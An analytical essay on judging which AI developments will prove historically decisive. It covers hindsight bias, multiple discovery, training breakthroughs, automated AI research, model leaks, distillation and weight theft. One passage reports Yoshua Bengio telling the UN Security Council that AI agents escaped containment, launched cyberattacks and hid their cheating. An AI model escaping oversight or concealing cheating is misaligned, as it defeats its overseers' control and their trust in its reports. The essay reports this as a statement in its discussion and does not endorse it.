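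People also misremember forecasts they really made. Fischhoff describes a related study in which people estimated the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to the rest. A dated, written forecast avoids this problem.

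*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, with evidence from many countries and from subjects as different as labour disputes and medical diagnoses. Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had more mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12. Both failures looked at depressive symptoms and report their results in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend a lot on the people and the task.

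*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns forecasters that a "seemingly surprise-free past" leads to a future full of surprises. Someone who thinks the rise of chatbots was obvious in 2017 will expect the next major change to be obvious too.

### The same songs in separate worlds

Some outcomes may be unpredictable even to people who remember and reason clearly. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this by letting the same music market develop more than once. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

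Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The worlds had similar audiences and the same songs, all starting with zero downloads, so any large difference between the worlds had to come from how early choices influenced later ones.

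Different songs became hits in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who could not see the download counts. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version, the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. Hits became bigger and harder to predict.

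Better market research could not have removed this uncertainty, because the outcome depended on what early visitors happened to choose. The process is much like a Pólya urn, in which the first few draws have the largest effect. Salganik and colleagues add that when people can see one another's choices, they appear to agree more, so the winners look predictable afterwards. Someone who had seen only one world would probably have attributed the top song's success to its qualities.

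The experiment left out advertising, critics and conversation between listeners, so the researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets. Offering few songs and letting people visit only once probably weakened the effect further. A music site is also very different from a scientific field, where a method has to work before others can copy it. The findings apply better to which company or product becomes dominant than to whether a technique is good.

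### The transformer and ChatGPT at first sight

The first referee of the transformer paper by Vaswani and colleagues called it "quite strikingly different" and praised it for making training much more efficient. Vaswani and colleagues report in the abstract that their model beat the best earlier English-to-German result by more than 1 point on BLEU, a standard score for how closely a machine translation matches human ones.

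Specialists therefore recognised a very good translation paper. They had little reason to compare it with a general-purpose chatbot that people would use for homework and programming, because nothing like that existed. They were a little like Darwin in the Welsh valley, except that much of what made the transformer important had not happened yet. An observer ranking the conference papers by excitement would probably have put this one near the top of its field without having a good reason to call it historic.

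ChatGPT's reception was the reverse. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and Sam Altman announced a million users within five days. Some experts were less impressed, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in January 2023 that its underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. He could be right about the techniques while the public was right that something important had happened.

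ChatGPT's rapid success was good early evidence that many people wanted a chatbot. It was weaker evidence that OpenAI's chatbot had to be the winner, because users, journalists and investors could all see what others were choosing. If another company had released a chatbot slightly earlier, it might have attracted the same people. How much that would have changed depends on what else would have been different, including how that company behaved.

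### The turning points people declared in 2026

Some executives declared in 2026 that the "singularity" was under way. Elon Musk had been saying so since January, Axios reported, and Sam Altman said the same on a podcast in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world was only in its "foothills". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred the term "the AI exponential", and his company said its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

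A week after his September essay on AI's turning point, Yoshua Bengio said in an interview that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He compared the safeguards it needs to nuclear arms controls. On 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. His proposals in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* included licensing, compulsory liability insurance and shared incident reporting. He said that humanity had found the courage to manage catastrophic risks before and that "This is one of those moments", but conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

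All of these people know far more about AI than most observers, and they may well be right. But their claims are forecasts about what later people will think or find, so it helps to write down now what would count against them. The tests below are examples, each to be checked at the end of 2030.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The singularity has begun (Altman, Musk) | People still choose the research goals and check the results, and AI improves no faster than in 2026 |
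| AI could soon do nearly all AI research and engineering (Anthropic) | Human researchers still do much of the work at the leading companies |
| The incidents of 2026 were a turning point (Bengio) | No major law, treaty or change in company practice followed from them |
| Governments must act now (Bengio) | Governments waited until 2029, and the same measures worked just as well |

Anthropic's claim is the hardest to score, because a claim that something "could" happen soon isn't disproved if it doesn't happen. Bengio's last claim is about leverage, and it could also be wrong if the chance to keep control had already passed by September 2026.

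The cable study suggests trusting these claims less the more specific they are. Diplomats' labels often pointed to the right subjects but rarely to the right documents. It is fairly safe to predict that AI in the 2020s will matter to historians, and much riskier to claim that the incidents of summer 2026 changed its course. Musk's date in January, Altman's in July and Bengio's in September can't all mark the same turning point, and historians could agree that the period was decisive without choosing any of them.

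The number of candidates also matters. Among the 1979 cables, the importance score flagged 10 percent of those that historians later selected and 0.23 percent of the rest. Suppose an observer of AI is equally accurate. If one in 100 events on the observer's list turns out to be historic, about 30 percent of the flagged events will be historic. If only one in 1,915 does, the figure is 2 percent. Either way, the observer misses nine out of ten historic events. Those rates come from diplomats, and nobody has measured them for AI, but the calculation is a reason to start with a short list of serious candidates and keep some attention for events that aren't on it. A routine document about a subject that few people care about in 2026 could become important, as the cable about hiring did.

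Public claims can also affect whether they come true. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 12,207-participant follow-up to the music experiment, researchers reversed the songs' popularity counts partway through. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. If investors believe an executive who says the singularity has begun, they may pay for the computing power that speeds AI up. A warning can prevent what it predicts. If Bengio persuades governments to license frontier AI and no disaster follows, many people in 2040 may believe the danger was never very serious.

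## Training runs and technical breakthroughs

A technical breakthrough changes the course of AI only for as long as someone else would have taken to make it. Sociologists have collected evidence on this delay since 1922, when William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once the component ideas exist and people want the result, someone will combine them.

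Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that many discoveries credited to one person would have been "multiples", made independently by several people, if rivals had not dropped the work when they saw it in print. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. About a fifth of the 264 happened within a single year, but about a third were spread over ten years or more. The first discoverer can therefore bring an invention forward by a decade even when someone else makes it later.

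Nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made, so these lists can't show how often someone else was close to making the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped different devices under one general name. Another economist, Don Patinkin, argued in 1983 that an idea should count as a person's discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not if they mentioned it in passing.

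The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance alone could produce numbers like Merton's. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples, about 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three. Each person has a 37 percent chance of being the only one to reach for their apple. If research works at all like this, many discoverers are replaceable and many aren't, so each breakthrough has to be checked separately.

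### Four breakthroughs and the teams close behind

| Breakthrough | Closest rivals | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | A Swiss group's similar network wins a traffic-sign contest, August 2011 | 13 months earlier |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Facebook's parallel translation network, May 2017 | 5 weeks earlier |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Models of similar size from Huawei, April 2021, and AI21 Labs, August 2021 | 11 and 14 months later |
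| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview of R1, November 2024; the full R1, January 2025 | 10 weeks and 130 days later |

AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The Swiss group, led by Jürgen Schmidhuber, had already trained the same general kind of network on graphics chips. AlexNet's contribution was to show that the method worked on a thousand categories of ordinary photographs, and this persuaded the rest of the field. Most leading entries in the next year's contest used similar networks. Someone else would probably have shown the same thing within a year or two, though this is a guess.

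Facebook's network came close to the transformer at translation, scoring 25.2 to the transformer's 28.4 on the English-to-German test. For translation alone, the transformer may have sped up progress by only months. Its importance for chatbots depends on whether Facebook's design would have improved as much when engineers made it larger.

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan described *scaling laws*, smooth curves showing how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. GPT-3 followed from this finding. Researchers at Baidu had reported similar curves in December 2017, but Baidu did not build a comparable model. In 2020, willingness to pay for such a training run was probably scarcer than knowledge of the curves. Of the two later models in the table, AI21's is more comparable to GPT-3, because Huawei trained its largest model on relatively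 little text.

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available *reasoning model*, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. OpenAI did not publish its method, but DeepSeek had a working preview of its own model, R1, within ten weeks. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model on the same day that DeepSeek released the full R1. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying from its models' outputs. If DeepSeek did copy, R1 is weaker evidence of independent discovery.

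The lags after GPT-3 and o1 are *replication lags*, because rivals knew the approach had worked. Without that knowledge, the same teams would probably have taken longer or never tried. A replication lag is therefore closer to a minimum for the delay in a world without the breakthrough than to an estimate of it.

Rivals may also copy a breakthrough long before they get its full benefit. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the leading models' score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the roughly twofold acceleration in 2024 occurred specifically at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not show a similar acceleration until late 2025. If both accelerations came from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects,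 Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit.

The speed-up also depended on the test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from one coding benchmark. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained their models for.

### Two Navier–Stokes proofs in ten weeks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can also happen without an outside force, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

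The results differ, so this is a close but imperfect case of multiple discovery, and the two teams dispute whether it was independent. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The answer matters a great deal for credit but much less for replaceability, because either way the world would probably have had a proof within months without OpenAI's run.

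The timing also suggests a shared cause. The problem had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. If solutions arrived at random, averaging one every 26 years, a second would follow the first within 73 days less than 1 percent of the time. Both teams relied on very capable AI models, and those models may have been much harder to replace than either proof.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

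*Algorithmic progress* means using better methods to get the same performance from less computation. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines which innovations produced that gain.

Researchers have used *ablations*, in which they remove one innovation from a model, retrain it and measure how much more computation it needs to do equally well. In small models, the innovations they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 10. They estimated from other studies that untested innovations contributed another factor of less than 10, for a combined gain of less than 100. Improvements also overlapped, so combining several could give less than the product of their separate gains.

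Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ under an old design and C⁻ᵇ under a new one, where C is the computation used. To match the new design's error, the old one needs more computation by a factor that grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20 percent larger than a, a tenfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by about 1.6, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 16.

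By extending their scaling curves to the largest training runs of 2023, researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency. About nine-tenths of it came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and DeepMind's 2022 correction to the 2020 scaling laws. The correction showed that developers should train smaller models on more text.

This is good evidence for a few large innovations, but it depends on comparing the transformer with LSTMs. Without the transformer, companies probably wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on LSTMs. They would have looked for something else, and the Facebook network shows that they already were. The gain over LSTMs measures how much better the transformer was than what came before, not how much progress would have been lost without it. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the size of the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained.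 They mention another researcher's argument that the original figure of 22,000 may be about ten times too high.

Small steps look more important in small models. In a public contest to train a copy of the small GPT-2 model as fast as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three over dozens of records. One new training method accounted for a noticeable part of this, but most records improved the time only slightly. Small and large models can differ in this way because many small improvements help at every size, while a few designs help mainly in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves only a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but is four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who tried it at the smaller size could easily discard it.

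### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

During *pretraining*, the first stage of a training run, a model learns to predict text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and argues that companies should use the measure for shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

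The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, with a break in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

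A sharp break may come from accumulated work rather than a single decisive run. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so the gains from two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power may have arrived together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the break in similar terms. If this is right, the run triggered the break, but most of the causes lay in earlier work that hadn't yet shown up in a model.

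*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve could be a product of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that the models' way of dividing text into pieces changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. To explain this gap, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

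### Why a decisive run may not look large

Loss can also stay almost still while a model's abilities jump. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that produced the reasoning models. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law work, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

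| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Someone watching only the loss would have picked out GPT-4.5 and missed o1. Counting the computation in a training run has a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training. A commenter there replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

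The figure matters because a California law and several other proposals use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that threshold could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ needs 100,000 chips for about 29 days, while a run of 10²⁵ needs 10,000 chips for the same time. The lower threshold will become outdated too. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two years.

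Computing power still matters. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But researchers also use it for thousands of experiments, and the decisive one may be small. An outsider who can count the chips in a data centre couldn't tell from how busy it is whether that experiment was running.

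### When AI does the research

The automation of AI research is the most discussed of the thresholds that are still ahead or perhaps just behind. Axios defines full "recursive self-improvement" as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a lower threshold from Anthropic's safety policy, which requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI's own research be a plausible reason for the increase. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

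Her main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

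Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If better methods used to supply 60 percent of progress and larger training runs the other 40, methods have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total (0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 ≈ 2). Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra's own range is four to nine, which she raises to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

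Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that only labour grew. A company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and counting that power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half. But if Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers faster, removing the AI would remove both the faster research and the extra computing power. AI's share then depends on whether the counterfactual keeps that computing power. Knowing that computing power mattered is still useful, since a government could restrict it.

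Other readings attribute less of the acceleration to AI. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration is mainly a later arrival of the reasoning gain that OpenAI had in 2024. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, even though engineers worked 1.6 times as fast.

Automation could also arrive without an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the full automation of AI research from a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating afterwards. He made a strong update towards the first coming soon but only a moderate one towards the second, because experiments may still need more computing power than companies have. The difference depends on how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before. In this invented example, the first takes twelve months:

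| Each doubling takes | Time for 2 doublings | Time for 5 | Time for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% as long as the last | 20 months | 33 months | 39 months |
| As long as the last | 24 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 10% longer than the last | 25 months | 73 months | 191 months |

After two doublings, the explosive case is about five months ahead of the slowing case, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Progress is smooth in all three cases, so no single day separates them. Historians may later choose a date for convenience, such as when a company first built a model without human researchers.

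Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting several measures that could show the change under way: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first could mislead, because AI might do 90 percent of the tasks while people still do the few that limit progress. A more direct test of AI's effect would be to take the AI tools away from some randomly chosen research teams for a month and compare their progress with that of the other teams, though a company racing its competitors would have little reason to do this.

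Outsiders may learn months late that a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

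## Model releases, leaks and thefts

Most of a model's effects on the outside world begin when people other than its developer can use it. How they get access affects how long those effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

| Route | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo | How rivals tend to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted release: the developer runs the model and offers access | Anyone the developer accepts | The developer can change, restrict or withdraw the model | They see how popular it is and hurry out their own |
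| Open-weight release: anyone may download the weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing, once people have copies | They build on it, and some release open weights too |
| Leak: someone posts the weights without permission | Anyone willing to use an unlicensed copy | Very little, though legal threats deter most companies | Hobbyists use it at once, while companies wait for a legal version |
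| Theft: someone takes the weights and keeps them | The thief, and any customers or allies | Very little, and the developer may not know | They don't, because they haven't heard about it |

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo people's reactions to it. If OpenAI had switched ChatGPT off after two months, Google would still have known that tens of millions of people wanted a chatbot.

### ChatGPT and the start of the commercial race

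OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT about two weeks before its launch. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, whose sources inside the company told him that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, executives ordered staff to release a free chatbot immediately, partly to collect feedback and partly because they feared a rival would do so first. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot built on an older model and launched it thirteen days later. The rival was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (Daily Sabah, 2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back for safety research.

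The best evidence that ChatGPT started a race comes from Google. CNBC reporters saw an internal memo telling the team behind LaMDA, Google's conversational model, to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects (*Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*, 2023). The memo gave ChatGPT as the reason, so the cause doesn't have to be inferred from the timing. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023), 68 days after ChatGPT was released.

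Google probably would not have moved so soon otherwise. Two of its researchers had built a promising chatbot more than two years earlier, but executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* summarises. Even after ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders told staff that they had to move "conservatively", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

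The evidence from investment is weaker. Microsoft agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, but it had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the news site The Information reported that the companies were in advanced talks about more funding. Venture capital was also already growing quickly before ChatGPT. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* cites figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that investment in generative AI had risen by 425 percent since 2020, to $2.1 billion in 2022, which means it more than doubled each year on average.

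The obvious substitute for ChatGPT's release is a launch OpenAI was already considering. According to Daily Sabah, the company had considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, 104 days after ChatGPT, and Anthropic launched Claude the same day. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that the public was underestimating language models and would have learned how capable they were anyway, probably from GPT-4.

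But releasing a chatbot isn't enough to start a race. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped earlier in 2022, and Meta took down another project, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI employees expected ChatGPT to fail too. GPT-4 was a much better model, so a chatbot built on it would probably have attracted plenty of attention, unless OpenAI had offered it only to paying customers. Another commenter in the same discussion thought people were excited about ChatGPT mainly because it was free and easy to use.

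These possibilities give a rough range for how far the release moved the start of the race. The probabilities are guesses:

| What would have started the race instead | Probability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's chatbot becomes popular first | 25% | 1.5 months |
| OpenAI's planned launch with GPT-4 | 60% | 3.5 months |
| That launch slips, flops or reaches only paying customers | 15% | 12 months |

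The average is about 4.3 months, and the last row, though unlikely, accounts for more than 40 percent of it. Someone who thinks Google would have stayed cautious for years without a popular rival should choose a larger number.

ChatGPT's effect on the arrival of AGI is probably smaller, because researchers were already working on better models. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader thought one to four weeks was too low and suggested eight to sixteen weeks.

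ChatGPT's release may have mattered most in determining which company took the lead. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* reports that in early 2023 Yann LeCun thought no laboratory was more than two to six months ahead of the others. Yet Anthropic, which had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah. If Anthropic had released Claude in the autumn of 2022, the race might have started at about the same time with a different company in the lead.

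### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but people kept sharing copies. Within about a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. On 13 March a Stanford group presented Alpaca, a LLaMA model it had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions.

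Meta released the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023. This time anyone could download the weights, and all but the very largest companies could use them commercially. If Meta would have done this even without the leak, then under the time-shift model, which counts only how much sooner something happened, the leak added at most 137 days of public access.

For some uses, the leak saved less time than that. The American company MosaicML released a small model with a commercial licence on 5 May, and a research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, later that month. Meta had also been offering access to researchers like those at Stanford, so Alpaca might have appeared on schedule without any leak. Companies gained little, because the leaked weights came without a licence to sell anything built on them. Hobbyists gained the most, with roughly two to four extra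 months of access to models they could run and modify at home.

The leak matters more if it caused the open release of Llama 2. Meta's managers had seen outsiders improve LLaMA for free, and with the weights already public, Meta had less to protect by keeping the next version closed. But Meta had published AI software and models for years and might have released Llama 2 openly anyway. Its internal records from that spring could help settle the question, especially any plans for Llama 2's licence written before 3 March.

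The leak probably has little effect on which open-weight models people can use now, whatever it did in 2023. Other developers have since released far better ones, including DeepSeek's R1, and as of late 2026 the strongest come from Chinese companies. Businesses use open-weight models in ordinary products. For example, the workplace software company Notion served them to its users through an outside supplier until November 2026.

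Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, so a leak of a typical closed model would now bring public access forward by roughly that long. But this is an average, and a leak would matter much more if the model had an ability that no open developer was close to matching, or if governments were about to restrict open releases.

### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without getting its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, throws out the bad answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce the good ones. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Stanford used distillation to make Alpaca, training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

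Collecting the answers is cheap compared with building a leading model. If a million tokens (short pieces of text) cost $15, for example, ten billion would cost $150,000. The developer still needs a good student model and the chips to train it, and the student learns only the knowledge and skills used to answer the questions.

In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from these models, beginning in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to companies using it to copy restricted abilities, in breach of the American developers'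 terms and through resellers that hide their customers' identities. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. Customers whom a company wrongly flags could also get worse answers.

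The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, but it gives weaker support for the claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying other models. The list of teacher models for R1 and DeepSeek's V3 includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, and GPT-5, released that August. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, so those models can have contributed only to later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough to be used for the original R1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

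The agencies also say that distillation makes development "significantly shorter", but their summary doesn't give a number of months. That number would help show how replaceable the American models are. A Chinese company that matches an American model within months is less of a substitute than it may seem if it learned from that model, because removing that model would slow the company too. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Without Fable 5, Kimi-K3 might have come later or been worse.

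Distillation also makes a hosted release harder to undo, because a company that withdraws a model can't take back the answers rivals have already collected. If it would be dangerous for a model's abilities to spread, the day customers get access may therefore matter more than the day the training run ends.

### Who could steal the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities the developer has disabled for customers. The usual reference on preventing this is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published in 2024 for RAND, an American research institute. They catalogued 38 ways to attack a developer and sorted attackers into five levels by the resources behind an operation:

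| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, on routine operations | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
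| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

Each level has a matching set of defences. The measures Nevo and colleagues considered most urgent included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and planning for dishonest employees. They thought companies could not defend against the fifth level without help from national security agencies.

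A model's size helps defenders. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which an intruder could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying it takes more than eleven days, which gives staff time to notice.

A breach in the autumn of 2026 shows that criminals can already reach some model weights. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. At first it saw no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. On 24 October attackers got into its development machines through a hacked cloud provider. Fireworks said in November that the intruders had also accessed some customers' secrets (such as software passwords), parts of datasets,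 and model weights.

It is unclear how useful those weights were. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls them "incomplete", while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls them "unfinished". A model with missing parts may not run, but one copied before its training finished might work fairly well. Neither account mentions weights from a frontier model.

The attackers who breached Fireworks may not have wanted the model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes them as a well-known criminal group after money, which puts them at about RAND's third level. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wider series of attacks in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. For most criminals, reselling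 access is easier than finding the chips to run a stolen model. A government trying to catch up in AI has different reasons to steal and would have no reason to announce a successful theft.

### When a theft would be decisive

Suppose a rival is where the leading company was six months ago. The rival has less computing power and advances half as fast, so it needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level. If it steals the leader's current model and takes a month to get it running, the theft saves eleven months.

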